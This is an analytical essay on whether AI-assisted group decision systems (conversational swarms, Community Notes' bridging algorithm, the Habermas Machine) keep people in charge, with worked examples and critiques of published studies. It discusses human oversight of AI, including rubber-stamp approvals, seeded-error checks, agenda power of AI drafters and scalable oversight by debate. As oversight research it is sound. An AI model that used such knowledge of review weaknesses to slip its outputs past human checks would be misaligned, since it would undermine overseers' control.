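# Can group decision systems keep people in charge as AI grows more capable?

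## Group intelligence systems, human agency and rubber-stamping

A group intelligence system is a procedure that turns the judgements of many people into one answer or decision. Juries and elections are old examples. Newer ones, which run online, include prediction markets, sites where readers rate each other's corrections, and software that lets a few hundred people hold something close to a single conversation. Each system combines the individual judgements using a formula or procedure called an aggregation rule. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft, summarise, advise or take part. This creates a problem that juries never had, because people may only be approving the AI's output, rather than deciding anything themselves, once it is better at the task than they are.

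The simplest aggregation rule is an average. Suppose five people guess the number of beans in a jar at 300, 450, 500, 650 and 850, and the jar holds 540. Their average is 550, which is off by 10, while the best single guess is off by 40. The average is closer because the high and low guesses mostly cancel out. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as a dollar, if some event happens. A price of 60 cents then works as a group forecast of 60%, and traders who stake more money move the price further.

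Live deliberation lets people argue before they answer. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed each of 50 professional games for five minutes, with AI agents linking the conversations, and forecast the result against the bookmakers' handicap. They were right on 31 of the 50 games (62%). Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and the study comes from the people who make the system, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as proof that it works. In crowd rating, people judge items that others have written, and a rule picks which ones to show. Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts on the social network X, uses a bridging algorithm, a rule that favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

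Researchers often split this field in two. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, reserve "wisdom of crowds" for pooling independent judgements from people who have little contact, and "collective intelligence" for groups whose members respond to one another, though they acknowledge that the literature disagrees about the boundary. The distinction matters here mainly because an AI can change which kind a group is. If all five bean-guessers first hear an AI estimate of 700, their guesses will probably bunch around 700, and their errors will fall in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

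### Five roles for the machine

Cui and Yasseri rightly place AI on a range from assistive tool to participating member, but that range is coarse, and it is useful to distinguish five roles. A tenants' association choosing a firm to mend its roof could use AI in any of them. As an adviser, the AI tells each tenant which bid looks soundest, and the tenants vote. As a drafter of options, it reads thirty bids and writes up the three that go on the ballot. As a summariser or mediator, it summarises a two-hour meeting for those who missed it, or writes a compromise that tenants on the top and ground floors can accept. As a full member, it has its own vote, which the voting rule counts with the rest. As an AI delegate, it speaks, ranks or votes for one person, such as a tenant who is abroad.

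A machine that drafts the options can influence a decision more than one that votes, so ranking these roles by how close the machine gets to voting is probably wrong. A full member with one vote in forty seldom changes the result. A drafter has agenda power, the influence that comes from choosing which options people vote on and how to word them. If it leaves the best bid off the ballot, no tenant can pick it.

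A mediator's influence is harder to see. Louis Rosenberg, the computer scientist behind the basketball study, explains in Big Think that the agents linking his small discussion groups add no information. But they select which arguments to pass to each group, favouring those most likely to challenge its members. That may well be good for the discussion, but it means software controls which arguments people hear from other groups.

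An AI delegate is hard to check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews every reply, she loses the benefit of having it, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she can't tell whether it honours her commitments. The paper proposes that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, and revise them after inspecting what it did. It is less clear whether a voter could do that for a ballot she has not yet seen.

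### Human agency: authority, understanding, effect

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency broadly, as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. For group decisions, a narrower definition is more useful because one can check it against a particular vote. Here, human agency means people's power to shape an outcome by their own judgement. It requires authority (they may decide), understanding (they can understand the choice) and effect (their decision changes the result).

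The roof example shows how each can fail alone. If the landlord's manager asks the tenants to rate the bids and their ratings sway him, they have read the bids and influenced the choice, but they have no authority, since he can stop asking next year. If the tenants have a binding vote but see only a one-line AI summary of each bid, which omits that the cheapest firm charges extra for scaffolding, they don't know what they are choosing. If they get both the vote and the full bids a week after the manager has signed with one of the firms, the association's rules still make it their decision and they understand it, but their vote has no effect.

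Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from a single person overseeing a risky AI system and reach a similar list. That person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work, and a vote held after the signing fits that description.

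In their account, self-control depends partly on working conditions. Their example is someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Tenants on their fortieth ballot of the month would be in much the same state, and would have every document available but read none of them. So understanding has to mean what people take in, not just what they have access to.

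Effect is harder to define for a group than for an individual. If the tenants choose a firm by 27 votes to 13, no single vote changed the result. Effect therefore has to be a property of the group, meaning that another firm would have got the job if enough tenants had judged otherwise.

### In the loop, and in control

People usually describe a machine as under control by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the machine's output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields that give the person different roles. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model.

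*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person *on* the loop by what would happen without her. A person in the loop is a gate, since the process yields no decision until she contributes. A person on the loop is a switch, because the system runs by default but she can stop it or change what it does. The tenants are a gate if the roof contract waits for their approval and a switch if it goes ahead on Friday unless they object, though the two might look nearly the same on a phone screen.

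Usage has not settled, though. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) reserve "human in the loop" for systems where the AI drives decisions and calls on people selectively, and use "AI in the loop" for systems where people decide with an AI's help. By that usage, a jury with an AI adviser has AI in the loop.

Requiring a person's approval guarantees very little oversight. Someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without thinking, is fully in the loop but oversees nothing, as Baum and Laux themselves stress. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses the same problem in the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and scholars had accepted the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that people, not computers, should remain in control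 of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. But nobody had a detailed theory of what the principle required. A person's presence is not enough, since someone can be present and still press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The counterfactual test for this, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is whether the system's behaviour would change accordingly if the reasons or the facts were different. A good record does not show that a system passes this test. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in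 the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition concerns responsibility. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper on putting the idea into practice, requires that what a system does, can do and may bring about be traceable to at least one designer or user who properly understands the system, both morally and technically. A tenants' platform that produces an absurd result fails this condition if neither its makers nor its users understood what it could do, however many people voted.

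Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires only that a system respond to human reasons, and they accept that these may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator. A voting platform could therefore be under meaningful human control if it followed the council that commissioned it, even if the residents' votes made no difference. Human agency in the sense above is stricter, because the judgement that counts must be that of the people who are supposed to be deciding.

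Baum and colleagues' distinction between near and distant reasons shows another way a system can fall short. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a ballot on a new roof can reflect the tenants' wish for a low price this month but miss their wish for a roof that won't leak for twenty years.

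### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval step that would pass the machine's proposal whether it was good or bad. Like tracking, rubber-stamping is defined by what would have happened if the proposal had been different, not by how often people approve.

When almost all proposals are sound, it is often impossible to tell a careful reviewer from a rubber stamp by their approval records. Suppose 99 in every 100 proposals are sound. A perfect reviewer, who passes every sound proposal and stops every bad one, approves about 99% of them, while a rubber stamp approves 100%. In a run of 100 proposals, there is a 37% chance that none is bad (0.99^100), in which case the two records are identical. Identical records become more likely as AI improves. If only one proposal in a thousand is bad, the records match in about nine out of ten such runs. Telling the two apart requires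 knowing what the reviewer would have done with a bad proposal, and the direct way to find out is to plant a known mistake, called a seeded error, among the real cases.

Frequent agreement proves neither negligence nor care. Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who watches and never intervenes is still doing real work, provided she would have stopped a defective output. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that an organisation can safely automate them. But a reviewer who approved everything without checking would produce the same record, and in that case the approvals would be no evidence of safety. Disagreement doesn't prove care either. A reviewer who rejects a random tenth of proposals can look more independent than a perfect reviewer, yet she still approves nine in ten of the bad ones.

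A group can rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations even when many of its members do not. The share of members who adopt the machine's answer instead of forming their own is called the deferral rate. Some may defer for sensible reasons and others from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. If 60 of 100 voters defer, whatever their reasons, a bad proposal that the machine recommends will pass by simple majority, even if the other 40 read it closely and all vote no. If approval requires a two-thirds majority, those 40 can block it. The value of a group's approval, unlike a single overseer's, therefore depends on the aggregation rule as well as on how attentive people are.

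### The machines of late 2026, and four positions

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November update from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI capabilities relevant to research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises the update's main finding that leading models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, but fall short of people where the work needs judgement. OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work are more modest. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents complete unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers still consider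 themselves better judges of which ideas deserve a test, though one of them doubted that this would last.

People who accept roughly that picture draw four conclusions about group decisions. Rosenberg argues in Big Think that large groups of people, properly connected, can reach superhuman performance themselves and so stay in charge. Others would let machines draft and propose freely, as long as people make the decision. A third view is that this approval becomes a formality as machines improve. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which radiologists come to confirm an AI's suggestions and lose the skill to catch its errors. A fourth view is that authority never depended on being the better judge, so a machine does not gain a right to decide by being more accurate.

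Some of the assumptions behind these positions can be tested. Rosenberg's argument depends on people still improving the answer when the machine is more accurate than they are. Arguments that ground human authority in something else don't depend on this. The case for letting machines make proposals assumes that group members will keep judging for themselves after the machine has advised them, and that the machine's framing, summarising and speaking for people won't shift the decision on their own. Any approach that relies on human review assumes that review will still work when proposals arrive faster than anyone can read them.

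## The case that connected human groups can match machines and stay in charge

In *Collective Superintelligence*, Louis Rosenberg (2025) predicts that AI agents will soon solve expert-level problems faster and more accurately than most employees. Once managers believe that machines know more and reason better than their staff, a state he calls "Cognitive Supremacy", he argues that they will tend to hand important decisions to the machines. He considers this dangerous because many of those decisions depend on human values, morals and interests as well as knowledge and analytical skill.

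His remedy is to make people cleverer as a group, until they reach what he calls "collective superintelligence", where the group solves problems better than any member, human or AI, could alone. If a few hundred employees could reach that level, a manager who wanted the best answer would have a reason to ask them, and their values would be part of the discussion that produced it. In an essay for VentureBeat, he argues that this is safer than training human values into a machine, since developers can't predict how well the training will hold up over time. In Big Think, he adds that the alternative to scaling up human collaboration is replacing it with AI. He is scathing about organisations that have software interview people one at a time and distil their answers into conclusions.

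Rosenberg claims that connected groups get smarter and that the people in them stay in control, but nearly all the evidence concerns the first claim.

### How Conversational Swarm Intelligence works

Rosenberg cites research finding that thoughtful discussion works best with four to seven people. With ten or twelve, it becomes a series of monologues, and with more than fifteen or twenty, a presentation. Large organisations therefore fall back on polls, which don't capture people's reasons or let them change each other's minds.

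His solution borrows from swarm intelligence, the biologists' term for how bees, birds and fish together reach decisions that none could reach alone. A fish in a school senses pressure changes from its nearest neighbours through an organ called the lateral line. Because these groups of neighbours overlap, a reaction to a predator spreads through the whole school, though most of the fish never detect the predator. People can't copy this directly because nobody can follow two conversations at once.

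Conversational Swarm Intelligence, which Rosenberg's company Unanimous AI also calls Hyperchat AI, uses software to make the groups overlap. It splits 100 people into, say, 20 chat rooms of five and puts an AI agent called a conversational surrogate in each. The surrogate reads the room's discussion, picks out a point and the reasons for it, and sends them to surrogates in other rooms, which bring the point up as ordinary conversation. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, describes a system that did this every 30 to 60 seconds. A matching program looked for the points that would challenge each room most, tracking which rooms had something new to pass on and which had waited long enough since they last heard from outside. Rosenberg argues that this relay also reduces the influence of loud, senior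 or early speakers, because a surrogate has to make their point again in every other room.

Nobody votes at the end. A language model reads each person's messages, estimates which option they support and how firmly, and the software averages the estimates. In the 2026 basketball study, Rosenberg and colleagues gave each group four options: bet 10 or 20 points on Team A, or 10 or 20 points on Team B. The formula was

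group forecast = (−2 × A20) + (−1 × A10) + (1 × B10) + (2 × B20)

where A20 is the share of the group's support that the model assigned to betting 20 points on Team A, and so on. A result below −0.08 counted as a pick for Team A, a result above +0.08 as a pick for Team B, and anything between as a toss-up. Participants could watch the average move as they talked.

The hybrid version adds a second kind of AI member, the contributor agent, which supplies facts, analysis or arguments that the people in a room have not considered. Early ones, called Infobots, only answered questions, using a stock of baseball statistics. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind that speaks without being asked. A language model scores the latest messages for how much the group needs information, for instance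 because someone sounded unsure or made a claim that conflicts with known evidence. A timing rule holds back less urgent contributions so that the agent doesn't dominate. The agent then searches the web and posts a short message with its source. In Rosenberg's design, each room has its own contributor, so people in different rooms see different facts, and he expects the useful facts to spread.

### What the groups have beaten

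*Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) reports the first large test, in which 241 people saw a photograph of a jar containing 659 gumballs. Each person chose one of ten possible answers alone, in a survey. The same people also discussed the jar for four minutes in 47 connected rooms. The average individual was off by 361 gumballs (55%), the average of the survey answers by 163 (25%), and the connected group by 82 (12%). But with only one jar, each method produced one group estimate, and the order could easily change with another jar. The significance test compared the connected group with the average individual, who also did worse than the survey average.

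The IQ study is better evidence because it used many questions. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, gave groups of about 35 people a standard test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. The groups had four minutes per question and got 80.5% right. Another 35 people from the same paid panel took the test alone and averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The researchers set that solo average at an IQ of 100 and counted 15 IQ points per standard deviation, which puts the groups at 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128. That score is relative to 35 paid survey-takers, so it isn't an IQ measured against the general population.

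The IQ of 115 that Rosenberg quotes for traditional "wisdom of crowds" methods comes from a simulation. The researchers randomly sorted solo answer sheets into six subgroups, took the most popular answer in each, then took the most popular answer among the subgroups. This got 64.1% right. A two-stage vote counts a subgroup split three to two the same as a unanimous one, so a single vote of all 35 people would probably have been a tougher comparison. Still, the large gap of 16 percentage points suggests that discussion corrected mistakes that voting would have kept. On one question, a wrong answer led at first, and the right one took a clear lead only after 106 seconds. It is harder to say how much the AI agents contributed, because the study had no groups that talked in separate rooms without them.

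Results from sport, where nobody can know the answer in advance, are weaker. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of 25 to 30 people who chose fantasy football players over 11 weeks and did better than 66% of people who chose by survey. In a hybrid study of fantasy baseball by Schumann and colleagues, groups of 25 fans with Infobots in their rooms spent a fixed payroll on players each week for ten weeks. The groups finished at the 73rd percentile, while their members averaged the 50th individually. More than four in five participants thought the Infobot had improved their decisions, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not adequately test whether it made the forecasts more accurate.

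*Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting real baseball games, but this figure covers only the 27 games in which the group expected a win by at least 1.5 runs. The group was right on 41% of the other 32 games. Overall, it was right on 34 of 59 games, or 58%, compared with the roughly 55% implied by bookmakers' odds for the same picks.

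The 62% accuracy of the 2026 basketball forecasts should be read with similar care. It leaves out six games that the researchers dropped as toss-ups, and it rises to 68% without the 12 games that the groups discussed least. Rosenberg and colleagues take this rise as a sign that discussion makes forecasts more accurate, which may be right. But the baseball study separated lively from quiet discussions at the average rate of conversation, while the basketball study set the cutoff at the bottom quarter, and researchers who can change the cutoff have more chances to find a good result. The groups' 62% compares with 52% for regular participants on their own and about 55% for the prediction market Polymarket, a lead over the market of three or four games.

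Rosenberg says the goal should be to outperform every participant, not just the median one. The basketball groups did well but fell short of that goal, beating 36 of the 43 regular participants. In the IQ study, the groups' average score was higher than the score of anyone who took the test alone. But those people were a separate sample, so the study does not establish the claim in Big Think that the groups consistently beat every member of their own teams.

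All these studies have authors from Unanimous AI, which Rosenberg founded in 2014 and which sells Thinkscape, the platform the studies tested. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote several. Unanimous AI's *Publications* page lists dozens of papers and articles, but many of the older ones concern a different system, in which people pull a puck around a screen instead of talking. The company's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers with no financial interest in Thinkscape should repeat the IQ study, with a straight vote and a set of unconnected chat rooms for comparison.

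### The missing comparison with current AI

A more serious gap, given Rosenberg's argument, is that the only AI model in any of these comparisons is GPT-4, which estimated the gumballs in 2023 and was off by 279 (42%). Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce its working, which contains an arithmetic error. GPT-4 assumed a jar 15 cm wide and 25 cm high and gave its volume as 1,767 cubic centimetres, but the formula it wrote gives 4,418. With the right volume, and gumballs filling about 60% of the space, the same assumptions lead to roughly 630 gumballs, which is closer than the connected group's estimate. This would have been partly luck, because GPT-4 had guessed the size of the jar. Still, a model that lost because of an arithmetic error in 2023 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Rosenberg qualified his claim at the time, writing in VentureBeat that the averaged survey was better than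 ChatGPT "for now".

The newest study, by Schumann and colleagues, comes closer to a useful test. Teams of four or five fans forecast baseball games in August 2026, and for each question a randomly chosen half of the teams had a scouting agent. Teams with the agent picked the winner 42 times out of 55 (76.4%), and teams without it 33 times out of 55 (60.0%). The agent made no reliable difference to forecasts of the total number of runs, and both sets of teams got those right less than half the time. The researchers suspect that the agent helps only people who already know something about the task. Several teams forecast each game, so the 55 picks cover at most 34 games, and one upset can count several times.

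The study did not test the AI forecasting alone. If the same model would have picked 70% of the winners without the fans, they improved its forecasts, but if it would have picked 80%, they made them worse. A manager deciding whether to keep people involved would want to know which is true, but can't find out from any of these studies.

### Intelligence as a property of institutions

A broader version of this view doesn't depend on particular software. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that individuals can't. He sees AI as another way to map and extend relationships among people. He says building AI as something separate makes it dangerous, because it lacks the feedback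 that would keep it stable, and less useful, because it isn't part of how people work.

Weyl's example is Kaizen, the Japanese manufacturing system, which gave factory workers selected information about the wider production process so they could improve their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so he says someone has to bet on which information matters most. Managers can make that choice in a factory, but a conversational swarm leaves it to the matching program.

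Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, extend the idea to machines. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, rather than from a single mind that improves itself until it outthinks everyone. They see language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier leaps of the same kind, since each combined existing minds in a new way. AI models rewarded only for correct reasoning began to produce internal debates between different points of view, which they take as evidence that reasoning is social even inside one model. They want to govern the mixed societies through "institutional alignment", which means giving agents defined roles and rules, much as a court depends on the roles of judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm,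 while a court's AI checks the risk scores used by the executive branch. They add that humans remain in the loop, and that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

This is a sensible account of where to put effort, but it secures less human control than it appears to. One of their historical examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. He was in the loop but lacked the understanding that human agency requires. The court analogy has a similar problem. If the role matters and its holder doesn't, nothing reserves the judge's seat for a person, and AI systems could check and balance each other with no people involved. That might still prevent any one machine from taking over, which would be very valuable.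 For people to stay in charge, though, the rules would have to reserve some roles for them and give those roles power over the outcome.

The network scientist Petter Holme calls Evans and his colleagues his greatest current role models, but he doubts the premise. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, and he takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now balance, connecting more agents won't help much. He would also stop arguing from analogies with human society, because AI may soon stop resembling it under commercial pressure, and he is wary of breakthroughs promised by people with a vested interest.

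Holme offers no measurements, and part of his complaint is that nobody yet knows which story is true. The 2025 baseball study may contain a small example of what he means. In 13 games the groups talked more than average but still reached no confident forecast. They were right in only four of those games, though with so few games that could be chance. Holme's distrust of analogies also applies to the bees. Bees choosing a nest site all want a good nest, so the swarm has a best answer to find. Tenants on the top and ground floors of a building may want different things from a new roof, in which case some of them won't get what they want even if their discussion "converges".

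### Whether a smarter group is a group in control

A method that helps a group decide accurately doesn't necessarily leave the group in control. Tenants who vote by a show of hands stay in control even when they choose badly, while a conversational swarm might choose well and still take the decision away from them because of how the software computes the result. Say 24 of 40 tenants mildly prefer roofing firm A and 16 strongly prefer firm B. The basketball formula gives (24 × −1 + 16 × 2) / 40 = +0.2, which favors B, although A would have won a vote by 24 to 16. There are good arguments for counting strength of feeling, but here a language model estimates it from what people type, so someone who writes bluntly may count for more than someone who hedges. The tenants would keep control if they could see the result and overturn it by a vote.

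Rosenberg and colleagues mention one trial on a question of values, in which 80 people discussed the Republican presidential primary. Within six minutes, the software had found significantly more support for one candidate than for the others, and the group had produced over 200 reasons. A secret ballot immediately afterwards would be a good check on whether the software had measured the group's support correctly. The gumballs, puzzles and ball games all had right answers that didn't depend on anyone's values. So these studies barely test whether the process preserves human values, even though that is Rosenberg's main reason for wanting people involved.

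People like the system. In the brainstorming study, two groups of about 75 thought up new uses for surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers, once in connected rooms and once in a single large chat. Over 80% of the 147 who answered the survey felt more heard in the connected rooms, and most felt more ownership of the result. This is unsurprising, since anyone would feel more heard among five people than among 75. But people can feel ownership of a result they did nothing to change, so the survey can't show how much influence each person had.

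The basic version does well on one part of human agency, because the surrogates add nothing and all the arguments come from people. A group with different views would usually get a different result. This is less certain in the hybrid version. In one of the 2026 baseball discussions, a team doubted the San Francisco Giants because of their pitching. The agent reported that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games, and the team shifted towards predicting only a narrow win for the Boston Red Sox. Boston won by two runs, so the shift helped. But the researchers had designed the agent to supply evidence without opinions that could sway the team, and a well-chosen fact still swayed the team. Counting messages wouldn't have revealed this influence, because the agents wrote only 18% of them and people talked as much as they did without an agent.

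Rosenberg also proposes an arrangement that could reduce the human role further. After a large first group has finished, later participants could join one at a time and argue with a "Pluribus" avatar, which speaks for everyone who came before. Its usefulness would depend on how faithfully an AI can summarise the earlier participants' views, because they would no longer be there to object to mistakes.

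The argument about managers also weakens Rosenberg's own case that connected groups can keep their authority. The software doesn't oblige managers to follow the group. If managers defer to whatever seems most capable, a connected group keeps its influence only while it stays ahead. Once a machine does better alone than people and machines do together, those managers have a reason to drop the people. Rosenberg could reply that people are included for their values, and he says in Big Think that AI will make solutions smarter while humans make them wiser. That is a better reason to include people, but it applies whether or not the group is smarter than the machine. It also calls for a rule about who decides, which a high score on a forecasting test can't provide.

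## The case that machines may propose as long as people decide

The simplest rule about who decides is to let machines draft any proposal but let only people vote. People already accept this arrangement with each other. A newspaper editor still controls the paper when reporters write the stories, and tenants who hire an architect still choose the roof. On this view, whoever can reject a draft has control, so it matters little whether a machine wrote it or whether anyone in the room could have written one as good. This position requires less of people than Rosenberg's, because they only have to tell good answers from bad ones, not produce answers as good as the machine's.

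### Machines write and people rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to X's Community Notes. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, propose that people and large language models (LLMs) both write notes for a shared pool, but only people rate them. A model would pick out posts that are spreading fast or look misleading, search for sources, reconcile the ones that conflict and write the note. Volunteers would still write notes, with an AI's help if they wanted it. The team expects people to stay useful on breaking news and niche subjects, and in predicting how readers will interpret a post. AI-written notes have appeared on X since September 2025.

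Using a model is attractive partly because it could respond in real time and reach obscure posts that no volunteer gets round to. Li and colleagues also argue that readers trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. They don't test this, and some readers might feel differently on learning that a machine wrote a note. The claim about control is better supported, because a note that nobody rates never appears, so a model can't publish anything on its own.

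### How the bridging algorithm counts the ratings

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until March 2022, a majority of raters decided whether a note counted as helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The bridging algorithm that replaced this rule predicts every rating with one formula:

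r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u would give note n. The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's generosity. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness apart from anyone's viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

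The software starts from a large, mostly empty table of who rated what, with no labels for which camp a rater belongs to. It finds values for all these terms together, choosing those that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Seventy belong to one camp (f_u = +1) and thirty to the other (f_u = −1), all are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2. A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Everyone in the larger camp rates note A helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it not helpful. In each camp, 40% rate note B helpful and 60% rate it somewhat helpful, for an average of 0.7.

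For note A, the formula has to give 1 in the larger camp and 0 in the smaller:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

so i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. For note B it has to give 0.7 in both camps, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5.

| | Larger camp (70) | Smaller camp (30) | Average of all 100 | Viewpoint, f_n | Score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

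A majority vote would show A, which 70 people called helpful, and reject B, which only 40 did. The bridging algorithm does the reverse. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the system's old name, introduced the algorithm and set the threshold for showing a note at an i_n of 0.40. Notes at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and those in between needed more ratings. The penalty on large values would change the exact figures in this example, but not the principle. Thirty people in the smaller camp can stop a note that seventy in the larger camp want, so an AI writer can't succeed by pleasing only one side.

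However, the algorithm can only bridge the main divide among raters. X keeps viewpoints to one dimension to avoid overfitting, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. Suppose 30% of each camp reject a note because they live in the country it describes and know the note is wrong, while everyone else finds it helpful. The average is again 0.7 in both camps, and the note scores 0.5. More generally, the score reflects what raters believe, so a false note that convinces both camps scores as well as a true one.

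The counting can at least be checked. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that anyone can reproduce the algorithm's decisions from public code and data. Members of a conversational swarm, however, have to trust the software's count.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind had already tried a similar division of labour on political disagreements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of up to five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other directly. Each person wrote a short opinion, and the machine drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common. The members ranked the drafts, criticised the winner in writing, ranked a revised set,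 and then chose between the two winners. Each question took about 15 minutes.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafting as a simulated election. One language model writes candidate statements, perhaps 32. A second, called the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the statements that do best go to the real people. In tests of the separate parts, the simulated election contributed most to how well people liked the results.

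The experiments' 5,734 participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred them, a clear but not overwhelming lead. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people simply shared their opinions. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements written after the criticisms gave minority views more than proportional weight. No policy depended on any of these statements, so the experiments can't show how people would feel about a compromise they had to live with.

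Participants had more influence over the text than Community Notes raters do, because their criticisms fed into the next draft. But they judged only a shortlist, since the reward model had already discarded most candidates based on its predictions of what people would like. This gives the machine some control over which options people consider. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so they can correct them.

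Their follow-up is mostly about scale. They acknowledge that a person can't easily check a statement that draws on 1,000 opinions, some of which the machine might have invented, and that maximising approval in a large group might produce something short and bland. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would generate a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Each of the 111 statements would draw on only ten inputs, and residents could check their own table's statement against the ten opinions behind it. However, each layer passes up only a compromise, so a view held by one person at every table could disappear at the first step, even though 100 people share it.

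According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe objected in 2025 that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the free discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández added that the choice of training data, voting method and target builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Habermolt* (2026) raises the more practical problem that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator works. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them, but that would abandon the rule that people do the judging.

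### Why judging should scale better than writing

People who hold this view expect human judgement to remain useful after machines take over the writing, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may not know how to move the robot's joints but can see whether it landed. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from the same principle in their work on supervising machines more capable than people.

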